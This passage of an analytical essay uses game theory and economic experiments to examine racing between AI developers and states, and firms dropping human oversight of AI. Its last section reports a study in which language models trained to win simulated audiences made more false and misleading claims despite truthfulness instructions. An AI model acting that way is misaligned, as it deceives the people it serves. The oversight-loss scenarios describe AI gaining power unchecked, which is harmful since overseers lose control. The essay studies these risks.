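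The effect of holding back also depends on how fast the whole economy grows. Suppose holding back always cuts a company's growth rate by a tenth. The company falls to half its rival's size when the rival has grown about 1,000-fold. That takes about 230 years if the rival grows 3% a year but only 23 years at 30%, so in a very fast economy a modest handicap could matter within a single board member's career.

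Fast growth also means that even a temporary penalty can do lasting damage. If a company loses 20 points of growth a year for two years and nothing afterwards, it ends up about a third smaller than its rival and stays that way. So Christiano could be right that human values impose almost no penalty in the long run, and Critch could still be right that the penalty is large in the early years. The outcome then depends on how soon AI becomes trustworthy enough for people to check it less often. Dai made the related point in 2019 that even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could lose us much of the future's potential value.

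### Who would put up with a smaller company?

Owners may have reasons to accept slower growth. One participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that a company can raise its share price in ways that harm its own shareholders. It might pollute the air they breathe, exploit them as customers, or destroy a competitor whose shares they also own. Someone with shares in every company in an industry gains little when one of them takes business from another. Such an owner might well prefer all of them to keep their reviews, although each company's managers may still have their own careers to consider.

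The forum essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, published in August 2025, extends Christiano's argument from one company to the whole economy. People would stop earning wages, but if AI owned nothing, all income would go to the human owners of capital. Competition gives these owners no obvious reason to let AI own things, since they could let it make money for them unsupervised and keep the proceeds. Even if AI earned wages, people could tax them. The essay accepts that this would concentrate wealth in a small fraction of humanity. A company could therefore stay under human ownership while most people had no say in it and received nothing from it.

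The essay describes itself as very rough notes, and its optimism depends on AI being well aligned. However, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if each AI is aligned with its user, because people would voluntarily keep giving AI more power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case against its own view. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several competing blocs, where people gain an advantage by using AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. They come to believe whatever justifies their behaviour, for instance that an AI's own projects are a good use of resources. People who object use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This extends Alchian's process to owners, because careful owners as a group control less and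 less even if each is content with a smaller company. The essay describes this argument as more convincing than expected, but also notes that vast numbers of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime and might fix the misalignment.

### Rivals who do more than compete

The growth arithmetic assumes that the careful company keeps whatever it has earned. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, an essay from March 2026, criticizes this kind of reasoning and names Christiano and Shulman among the influential people who often apply economic ideas to forecasts about AI. It defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. Economists usually consider the gains and losses from a small change, but power often depends on what happens in the worst case. For example, moving American factories abroad was efficient,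 but it left even military supply chains dependent on China.

A company with half its rival's revenue might be comfortable for decades if the law protects its property. But a rival that supplies its software and electricity may be able to threaten it long before the company runs out of money. The essay doesn't analyze the 2021 exchange, and it credits economic thinkers with some good forecasts about AI, such as how much money would flow into the industry. One possible explanation it considers is that economic reasoning works best over short periods, while institutions stay roughly the same. If so, such reasoning is least reliable over the long run, when Christiano expects owners to collect their proceeds.

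Christiano did see this danger. He thought that competition between fast and slow savers would do harm mainly through insecure property rights or war, so people should think about treaties to prevent them. Shulman was fairly optimistic about such bargains. In 2021, he put the American economy at more than $20 trillion, the Chinese economy at more than $14 trillion, and the world economy at more than $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of such powerful governments could accept a large penalty and still stay ahead of everyone else, and that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders if their own deaths were approaching. He thought the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

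Critch put the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10% or more, which is compatible with the governments probably reaching a bargain. Shulman said a bargain could become much harder to reach if AI lets small companies and countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them.

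## What game models say about racing and holding back

Even if both sides of a race would rather stop, an agreement to stop can fail because each may still gain by breaking it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, summarises and then rejects this popular argument, which says that we can't stop, even though we would like to, because if we don't build it, they will. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when the argument works. That depends mostly on how much each side would lose in a disaster.

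### One race, three different games

Suppose two developers are racing to build a powerful AI system, and each can hold back or press on. The system is worth 100 units in total. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one presses on, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of disaster is zero if both hold back, 15% if only one presses on, and 20% if both do. In a disaster, each developer loses *L* units. A developer's expected payoff is its share of the system's value minus the chance of disaster times *L*.

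The table gives one developer's payoffs for three values of *L*. The other developer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| This developer | Its rival | Share | Chance of disaster | Payoff if *L* = 100 | Payoff if *L* = 400 | Payoff if *L* = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Presses on | Holds back | 80 | 15% | 65 | 20 | −40 |
| Holds back | Presses on | 20 | 15% | 5 | −40 | −100 |
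| Presses on | Presses on | 50 | 20% | 30 | −30 | −110 |

At *L* = 100, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by pressing on, whatever its rival does: 65 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 30 instead of 5 if the rival presses on. So both press on and get 30, although both could have had 50 by holding back.

At *L* = 400, a developer that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 50 is better than 20. If it expects the rival to press on, it should press on too, because −30 is slightly better than −40. This is a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the outcome in which they both hold back, but they can get stuck in the one in which they both press on.

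At *L* = 800, holding back is best even for a developer that is certain its rival will press on.

The game changes at *L* = 200 and again at *L* = 600. Pressing on always gains a developer 30 of the prize. If the rival is holding back, pressing on also adds 15 percentage points of risk, so it stops being worthwhile when 15% of *L* is more than 30. If the rival is already pressing on, it adds only 5 points, so *L* has to be three times as large before holding back is better.

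The game at *L* = 800 arises only because one developer's restraint reduces the risk from 20% to 15%. If a single reckless developer created the full 20% risk by itself, a developer facing such a rival would be 30 better off pressing on, however terrible the disaster, because holding back alone would not reduce the risk.

*L* also includes only the developer's own losses. Suppose a disaster causes 2,000 in damage, and each developer bears 100 of it. The developers are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and when both press on, everyone else faces an expected loss of 360. If a liability law made each developer pay for another 300 of the damage, *L* would be 400 and they would be in a stag hunt instead. But liability can raise *L* only so far, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

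The online essay *Safety and performance with competing managers* describes an extreme case of this. Taking a risk triples a company's payoff from 1 to 3 but adds an independent 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both companies take the risk, disaster is 75% likely and each company's expected payoff is only 0.75. Both still take it, because neither can end up with less than zero. If each company also lost more than 1 in a disaster, both would play safe.

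### Assurance and enforcement

People call both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt "coordination problems", but they need different solutions. In a stag hunt, the developers need assurance, meaning good enough reason to expect restraint from each other. In the example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than

300/*L* − 1/2

At *L* = 400, a 25% chance that the rival will hold back is enough for a developer to hold back too. That chance has to be at least 50% at *L* = 300 and about 93% at *L* = 210. So two developers can both be in a stag hunt and still need very different amounts of trust to hold back.

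Assurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. At *L* = 100, a developer that knows its rival will hold back can still earn 65 by pressing on, so it needs a penalty to stop it. A fine of more than 15 for pressing on would turn the game into a stag hunt, because a developer would no longer gain by breaking away from mutual restraint. A fine of more than 25 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. An inspector who could only report what each developer was doing might therefore be enough at *L* = 400, but at *L* = 100 someone would also have to penalize a developer that pressed on.

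### A pledge that binds only if the other side signs

Neither developer can bring about mutual restraint alone, but each can decide whether to offer it. Suppose each may sign a conditional pledge to hold back if the other signs too. If only one signs, the pledge binds neither of them, and they go on as before. At *L* = 100, "as before" means that both press on, so a developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
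|---|---|---|
| **This developer signs** | 50 | 30 |
| **This developer refuses** | 30 | 30 |

Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better if the rival signs. The same is true at *L* = 400, where signing guarantees a developer 50 if the rival signs, while refusing means the developers must rely on trust and may end up at −30. Signing also does no harm at *L* = 800, when both would hold back anyway. A developer should therefore sign even if it doesn't know which of the three games it is in.

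Both developers might still refuse to sign. If each is sure that the other will refuse, neither gains by signing, so mutual refusal is also stable. But the competitive penalty can't explain that refusal, because a developer that signs alone doesn't incur it. Being unable to hold back alone might be a good reason to press on, but it doesn't justify rejecting the pledge. So the developers face a collective action problem, and each still has a decision to make.

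This argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The pledge really binds.** Otherwise, at *L* = 100, each developer could sign and then press on.
- **Each developer can observe what the other does.** A rule against pressing on is of little use if a developer can do it secretly.
- **There is no third racer.** If another developer presses on, the two that signed lose business to it and still face a disaster. They could make the pledge depend on the third developer's signature, but then any of the three could block it.

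The two developers in the example are also equally strong. If one were far enough ahead to get 75 in an open race, it could expect 55 at *L* = 100 when both pressed on. It would therefore refuse a pledge that gave it only 50, but it might accept one that gave it a larger share.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. It argues that if one state credibly promises to cooperate on condition that the other does, the other has reason to promise the same. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could make such a conditional commitment binding when their survival is at stake, and they rely more on verification. Companies can make binding promises more easily, since a court can enforce a contract between them.

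### How rivals' number, skill and knowledge affect the danger

In the two-developer example, the chances of disaster are fixed. In most of the research models, each racer chooses how careful to be, and the danger of the race depends on those choices.

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

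The maximum *µ* represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At *µ* = 2, abandoning all caution gains a team half as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. For that case, with enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
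| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about each other's skill. If teams know everyone's skill, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. If each team knows only its own skill, the weak teams take the big risks, and they are less likely to win. The danger falls as skill matters more. At *µ* = 6, the risk with two teams is about 4% when they know only their own skill and 16% when they know everyone's.

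The risks in the table are high partly because of the assumed payoffs. At full enmity, a team loses no more from a disaster than from a rival's success, so it has little reason for caution if it expects to lose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams raise the risk. If enmity is 0.5, *µ* is 6 and teams know only their own skill, the risk is about 2% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat four others than one.

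In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead allows for luck. It models two states that each divide their effort between safety and performance, and adds a measure of how "decisive" a lead in performance is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 10.

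They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, since there is more to gain by cutting corners. Knowing a rival's capability can increase or reduce the danger, because two states that discover they are far apart compete less, while two that discover they are close may abandon caution. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, sharing this knowledge makes a highly decisive race more dangerous and any other race safer. So the warning about too much knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* depends heavily on the assumption that even a tiny lead wins the race.

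Overestimating a rival can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's remark, printed in *Newsweek* in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, provided that it is only moderately hostile to the leader or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 version of this work as finding that a larger gap between the competitors makes a race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high. A leader therefore can't assume that its lead gives it time to be careful, because a hostile rival that is far behind may take the risk of using the technology anyway.

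### The most reckless player

In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, more competitors make the race safer, although a single developer would be safer still. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which improves the player's chance of winning a prize. But if any player exceeds a limit that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a disaster.

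The danger depends entirely on the loosest player. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so in every stable outcome (setting aside those in which players choose at random) all players are equally loose. How strict they can all be depends on the player that values winning most, because it is the first to loosen. Even very cautious players end up as loose as that player requires.

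Additional competitors encourage restraint because each player is then less likely to win by loosening its restrictions slightly, while a disaster would be almost as bad for it as before. In Polborn's example, each player values avoiding disaster ten times as much as winning the prize. With two players, the lowest stable risk of disaster is about 7% if being stronger helps a player win moderately, but 42% if it helps ten times as much on Polborn's scale. When strength is decisive enough, all players abandon restraint completely, even for a tiny prize.

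Polborn's example probably overstates how much extra competitors help. With ten players and the more decisive contest, its formula gives a risk of about 21%. But the formula only rules out gains from small deviations, and at that level a player would gain by loosening its restrictions by a tenth. Under the paper's full condition for a stable outcome, the risk can't be lower than about 34%. That is still lower than with two players, but by much less than the formula implies.

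In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, while in Polborn's, any player can. The two models also treat winning differently. Neither shows whether the world would be safer with three leading developers or ten. Polborn's model assumes that holding back alone is futile, so it can't be evidence for that claim. In reality, a developer that released a less dangerous system might reduce the total risk, as in the two-developer example.

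### States racing for superintelligence

Recent papers about states often start with the question of which game they are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, modelled two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that proceeds carefully while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

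(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Otherwise, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 25%, the game changes when *c* reaches 20. But careful development is never best against a rival that accelerates, however high the cost, because one accelerating country is enough to create all of the risk.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a race that continues for an unknown number of rounds. Each country can then threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. This threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if both countries expect many more rounds and do better in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as the technology gets closer, because a country that expects to win in the next round has little reason to fear later punishment.

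Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in the race should see it as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, other nuclear powers might attack to stop a rival from gaining that advantage, and losing control of such a system would be catastrophic for the state that built it. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power over their own country. They conclude that each state should prefer mutual restraint to winning a race.

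In these models, a state might still build superintelligence. If it thinks that building would bring a 10% chance of losing control, that holding back would leave a 20% chance of a rival building it, and that a rival's success would be just as bad as losing control, it will build. If an agreement brought the chance of a rival building it below 10%, the state would do better to hold back.

They also argue that a state needs less trust if mutual restraint is much better than a race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for a state that races alone and 0 for the state it leaves behind. With those numbers, holding back is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. If the state left behind gets −50 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 86%, even though the payoffs for mutual restraint and a race haven't changed. States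 that fear being at a rival's mercy may therefore need very good verification, even in a stag hunt.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when a state should stop developing superintelligence. In their model, a state that pauses develops the technology with complete safety but more slowly, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. They compare how bad a disaster would be with how good it would be to win safely. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

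| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck involved | Disaster at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | At least 8.9 times |
| Winner takes all, more luck involved | At least 0.8 times | At least 2.2 times |
| Loser keeps some benefits, little luck involved | At least 0.8 times | At least 5.9 times |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in a stag hunt, just as the developers in the earlier example are between *L* = 200 and *L* = 600. If one state is far ahead, it may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the other races because that is its only chance of winning.

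Roussel and colleagues think that states may be moving towards a pause because fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and the creation of government AI safety institutes. This shows that more people take the danger seriously, but not that any government thinks a disaster would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A government can sign a declaration without giving up much. The paper was an unreviewed preprint, and several of its contributors work for or advise organisations including the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban.

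Another RAND publication, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also concludes that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation. In several models, then, enough shared danger can give rivals a reason to stop together, but none of these models can measure how much danger the people in charge believe there is.

### Many adopters, slow harm and people who doubt the danger

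These models fit a few developers or states racing for a single prize much better than they fit the thousands of adopters in the gradual stories. Suppose 1,000 companies can each gain 30 by removing human oversight, and each one that does so adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk of disaster, for a total of 20%. Keeping oversight would then be worthwhile on these grounds alone only if a company stood to lose more than 150,000 in a disaster. Like one of Glover's beans, each company's contribution adds to the harm but is too small to change that company's decision. So even if the leading developers are in a stag hunt, the companies that use their systems are probably in a prisoner's dilemma and need enforcement to hold back.

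The models also treat disaster as a single event, whereas in the gradual stories people lose influence bit by bit, and much of the harm comes long after the profits. A developer that discounts the future by 5% a year would value a loss of 400 in 30 years at about 93 today. In the two-developer example, this discounting turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But slow harm also gives rivals more chances to see and respond to each other's actions, which helped sustain restraint in the RAND model. This advantage is smaller if a company that falls behind early can never catch up.

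Finally, most of these models assume that everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose *L* is 400 for both developers, but one believes a disaster is only a quarter as likely as the other thinks. The doubter calculates as if *L* were 100, so it presses on whatever its rival does. The worried developer knows this and presses on too, because −30 is better than −40, and assurance can no longer stop the race.

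A conditional pledge could still stop the race. The doubter expects 30 from an open race and 50 from mutual restraint, so it has reason to sign even though it thinks its rival is exaggerating. But a developer that sees no danger at all expects 50 either way, and would refuse to sign if the pledge had any downside. It would hold back only if evidence changed its mind or a law required it to.

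## What experiments show about groups facing a shared loss

A stag hunt has a good stable outcome and a bad one, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one people will reach. Researchers have tested this with real money, typically in experiments where students at separate computers can pay towards a common target and all of them lose money if the group falls short. Most of these studies had climate negotiations in mind rather than AI, but the ten boards face a problem with the same structure, in which restraint is worthwhile only if enough others hold back too.

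### Paying to avoid a likely loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

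If every student paid a fair share of the target, €20, each kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody paid, a student could expect to keep €4 on average at a 90% risk of loss, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Only half of the groups facing the 90% risk reached the target. The others narrowly missed it, so they paid most of the target amount and still faced the loss. One group in ten reached the target at 50%, and none did at 10%.

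At 10%, even a group that cooperated perfectly would have done better on average by taking its chances, so the failures there are not a tragedy. But at 90%, every student had a strong reason to want the target met, and half of the groups still missed it. The 90% case tests the part of the gradual stories in which everyone would prefer a safer outcome and nobody can secure it alone. The difference between the two cases also suggests that beliefs about the danger matter a great deal. A board that puts the chance of losing human control at 10% might refuse to pay for a safeguard that it would buy at 90%.

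### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The students in that experiment knew the target exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, out of €11 provided for the purpose. Every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. (Each student also had a separate €20, so that nobody could go home owing money.)

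Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. They then made one binding decision, and the experiment ended.

In some groups, the students knew that they needed 150 chips. In others, the threshold was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel on a computer picked it afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss, which was either €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20.

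Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know how bad it would be. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but still suffered it.

The students who did not know the threshold were concerned about the danger. On average, they proposed a target of about 166 chips, higher than the 150 that the other groups proposed. They pledged almost 16 each, or nearly 160 per group, but each group then bought fewer than 80 on average.

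### Why an uncertain threshold is so much harder

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and each student is buying 15 expensive chips, just enough for the group to reach it. A student who buys one fewer saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short, so hardly anyone would want to buy fewer.

If the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays each student, a buyer who spends €1 on a chip gets back €0.20, and the ten students together get back €2. The group should therefore buy as many chips as it can, but each student would rather the others bought them. If all ten buy 20 chips, each ends up with €30. A student who skips the expensive chips while the other nine buy them can expect €38. If nobody buys any chips, everyone ends up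 with €16.

So uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the size of the loss and the average threshold of 150 stay the same. Every member's contribution is decisive when the threshold is known exactly, but when it is uncertain, each contribution only makes the disaster slightly less likely, and most of that benefit goes to other people.

The narrower the range, the more each chip reduces the risk, so an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is less than about 15.8 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested whether behaviour actually changed at that width by comparing five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each.

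| Where the threshold could be | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if the group is one short | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

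The six remaining groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. None of the groups in the third row escaped it, although their range was only ten chips wider. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match those of the 2012 paper exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and don't count as an independent replication.

In the gradual stories, nobody knows how many companies can drop human review before people are unable to bring it back, or whether there is such a threshold at all. Christiano's proxy story may have no point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, and the board in Critch's production web cuts back its meetings a little at a time. Each board can reasonably think that its own decision probably won't be the one that matters. If human control weakens bit by bit, there is no threshold to fear, and a company that holds back gets only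 its own small share of the benefit.

The AI case is also harder because the students knew the odds, whereas no one can say with any confidence that the point of no return lies between, for example, 30% and 60% of corporate decisions. Research that narrows the range might help, but the experiment suggests that it could go on for a long time without changing anyone's behaviour. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no group from the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a tipping point tend to arrive late, when few options are left.

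More hopefully, the range of possible thresholds that a group can tolerate in the model grows in proportion to what each member stands to lose. If the loss had been more than €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth its price even with the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. So an actor that expected to lose everything in a disaster might hold back despite great uncertainty, as long as its own restraint noticeably reduced the risk. This could be true of a leading developer but is much less likely to be true of one adopter among thousands.

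### What the students' pledges were worth

Students in every group were free to break a pledge, but pledges were very reliable in the groups that knew the threshold and nearly worthless in other groups, where it was very uncertain. Students who knew the threshold used pledges to tell each other what they were going to do, while those who faced the uncertain one mostly used them to encourage others to pay. Many proposed a target below 200 because they thought a lower figure would seem more credible to the rest of the group.

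When an AI developer breaks a public pledge, the reason may be that keeping it was never in the company's interest, and its rivals may have been able to work this out when the pledge was made. The company could still have been honest at the time and cared about the danger. In that case, penalties would do more good than better communication. Barrett and Dannenberg similarly recommend addressing climate change through enforcement, such as trade restrictions, rather than relying on fear of disaster.

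Even the successful version of the game was fragile. Two groups failed despite knowing the threshold, because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. In the hopeless version, people were less selfish than the theory predicts. A purely self-interested student would have bought nothing, and about 30% did that, but slightly more bought exactly ten chips, taking all of the cheap ones and none of the expensive ones. Companies might similarly pay for safeguards that cost them little, but not for ones that would slow them down.

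### When the least careful member decides

In the chip game, a generous member can make up for a stingy one. In other situations, the result depends on whoever does the least. For example, one unguarded system might be enough to let in an attacker, and in Polborn's model of competing developers, the danger depends entirely on the laxest developer.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the classic experiment on such "weakest-link" games in 1990. Each player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. As Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, sets out the rules, a player's payoff in dollars for each round was

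0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort)

Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only $0.10. After each round, the players learned the lowest choice.

Nobody can gain by cheating in this game, because if everyone else chooses 7, the best choice is also 7. It is a stag hunt with seven levels, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the other players will choose. That doubt was enough to make every large group fail. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome, while in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third.

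Weber also brings together later experiments with similar games. These are the results in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | Someone chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that *all* of the others will choose 7. A single partner has to be at least 50% likely to do so, but if there are fourteen others who decide independently, each has to be about 95% likely. So a player in a large group can think each of the others is very likely to choose 7 and still sensibly choose 1.

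These results are bad news for the ten boards, and worse for a whole industry of adopters. Judging by the previous models, adopters are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a law or a very large shared danger moved them into a stag hunt, many separate companies might still settle on the bad outcome. The results fit well with Critch's claim that one company cannot reverse the process by itself. In a group that has settled at 1, a player who moves up to 7 alone loses $0.60 and helps nobody.

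Losing human control is less clearly a weakest-link problem. If the harm depends on how much of the economy runs without people, one careless company does limited damage and the chip game is the better comparison. The large groups in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment also had no way to talk, whereas groups of ten in the chip game could exchange pledges and usually succeeded when they knew the threshold. But Weber cites experiments in which large groups in weakest-link games still had trouble coordinating after they were allowed to communicate.

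Weber's own experiment suggests that building a group gradually may work better. He started with two players and added others one or a few at a time until there were twelve. When the newcomers had seen the results of all the earlier rounds, several of the groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. None of the five groups that began with twelve people managed this, nor did the groups whose newcomers knew nothing about the earlier rounds. Trust between two players could therefore spread to a larger group, provided that each new member could see the record. A large group that failed when it started from nothing was not necessarily incapable of cooperating, so an industry's failure today does not show that it could never have succeeded by another route.

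### Students in place of boards and governments

It is unclear how far these results generalise to companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The stakes were a few tens of euros or less, and the students in the chip game made only one decision that counted. The experimenters also set the threshold, told everyone that it existed and made sure that the loss followed, so nobody could dispute whether the danger was real, as people do with AI.

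The most important difference is that the players were not rivals. A student who bought the expensive chips ended up poorer than one who didn't, but the richer student could not use the savings to take the other's place in the game. A careful company, by contrast, may lose its customers and investors to a careless one. These experiments therefore measure how well people cooperate when holding back costs them money without letting a rival displace them. Many groups failed even so, and adding rivalry would probably make cooperation harder.

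Other differences favour companies and governments. They know whom they are dealing with and can negotiate for years, sign contracts and inspect each other, whereas the students were anonymous and had an hour or two at most.

Boards and governments also make decisions for other people. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a version of Milinski's game with 630 students from five German universities, in which some groups elected representatives to decide how much to pay. Voters favoured representatives who extorted cooperation by paying little and leaving the others to make up the difference. This can work if the other side gives in. Shareholders who choose a chief executive for toughness might benefit in the same way, but two tough executives facing each other could easily leave the target unmet.

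### Language models that compete for an audience

The gradual stories are also about the AI systems themselves. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI to win customers, voters or attention makes it less honest. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote sales pitches for real electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles.

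For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards, GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked the new messages for false or harmful content.

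The table gives the results of the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain in points | Messages with false content before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
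| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Across five measures and two models, unwanted content increased in nine of ten cases. The exception was the accuracy of Llama's social media posts, which improved.

The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which the paper's abstract reports together, come from different training methods. The 14% rise amounts to about four more misleading pitches out of 1,024, roughly 27 instead of 23. El and Zou also repeated the work with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by personal biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but false content in the campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement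 fell slightly.

Still, the experiment demonstrates a step that the proxy story depends on, because training on what an audience preferred produced more false claims even though the instructions forbade them. In one example, an untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of, while the trained one described it as soft silicone, a detail that appears nowhere in the product description. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

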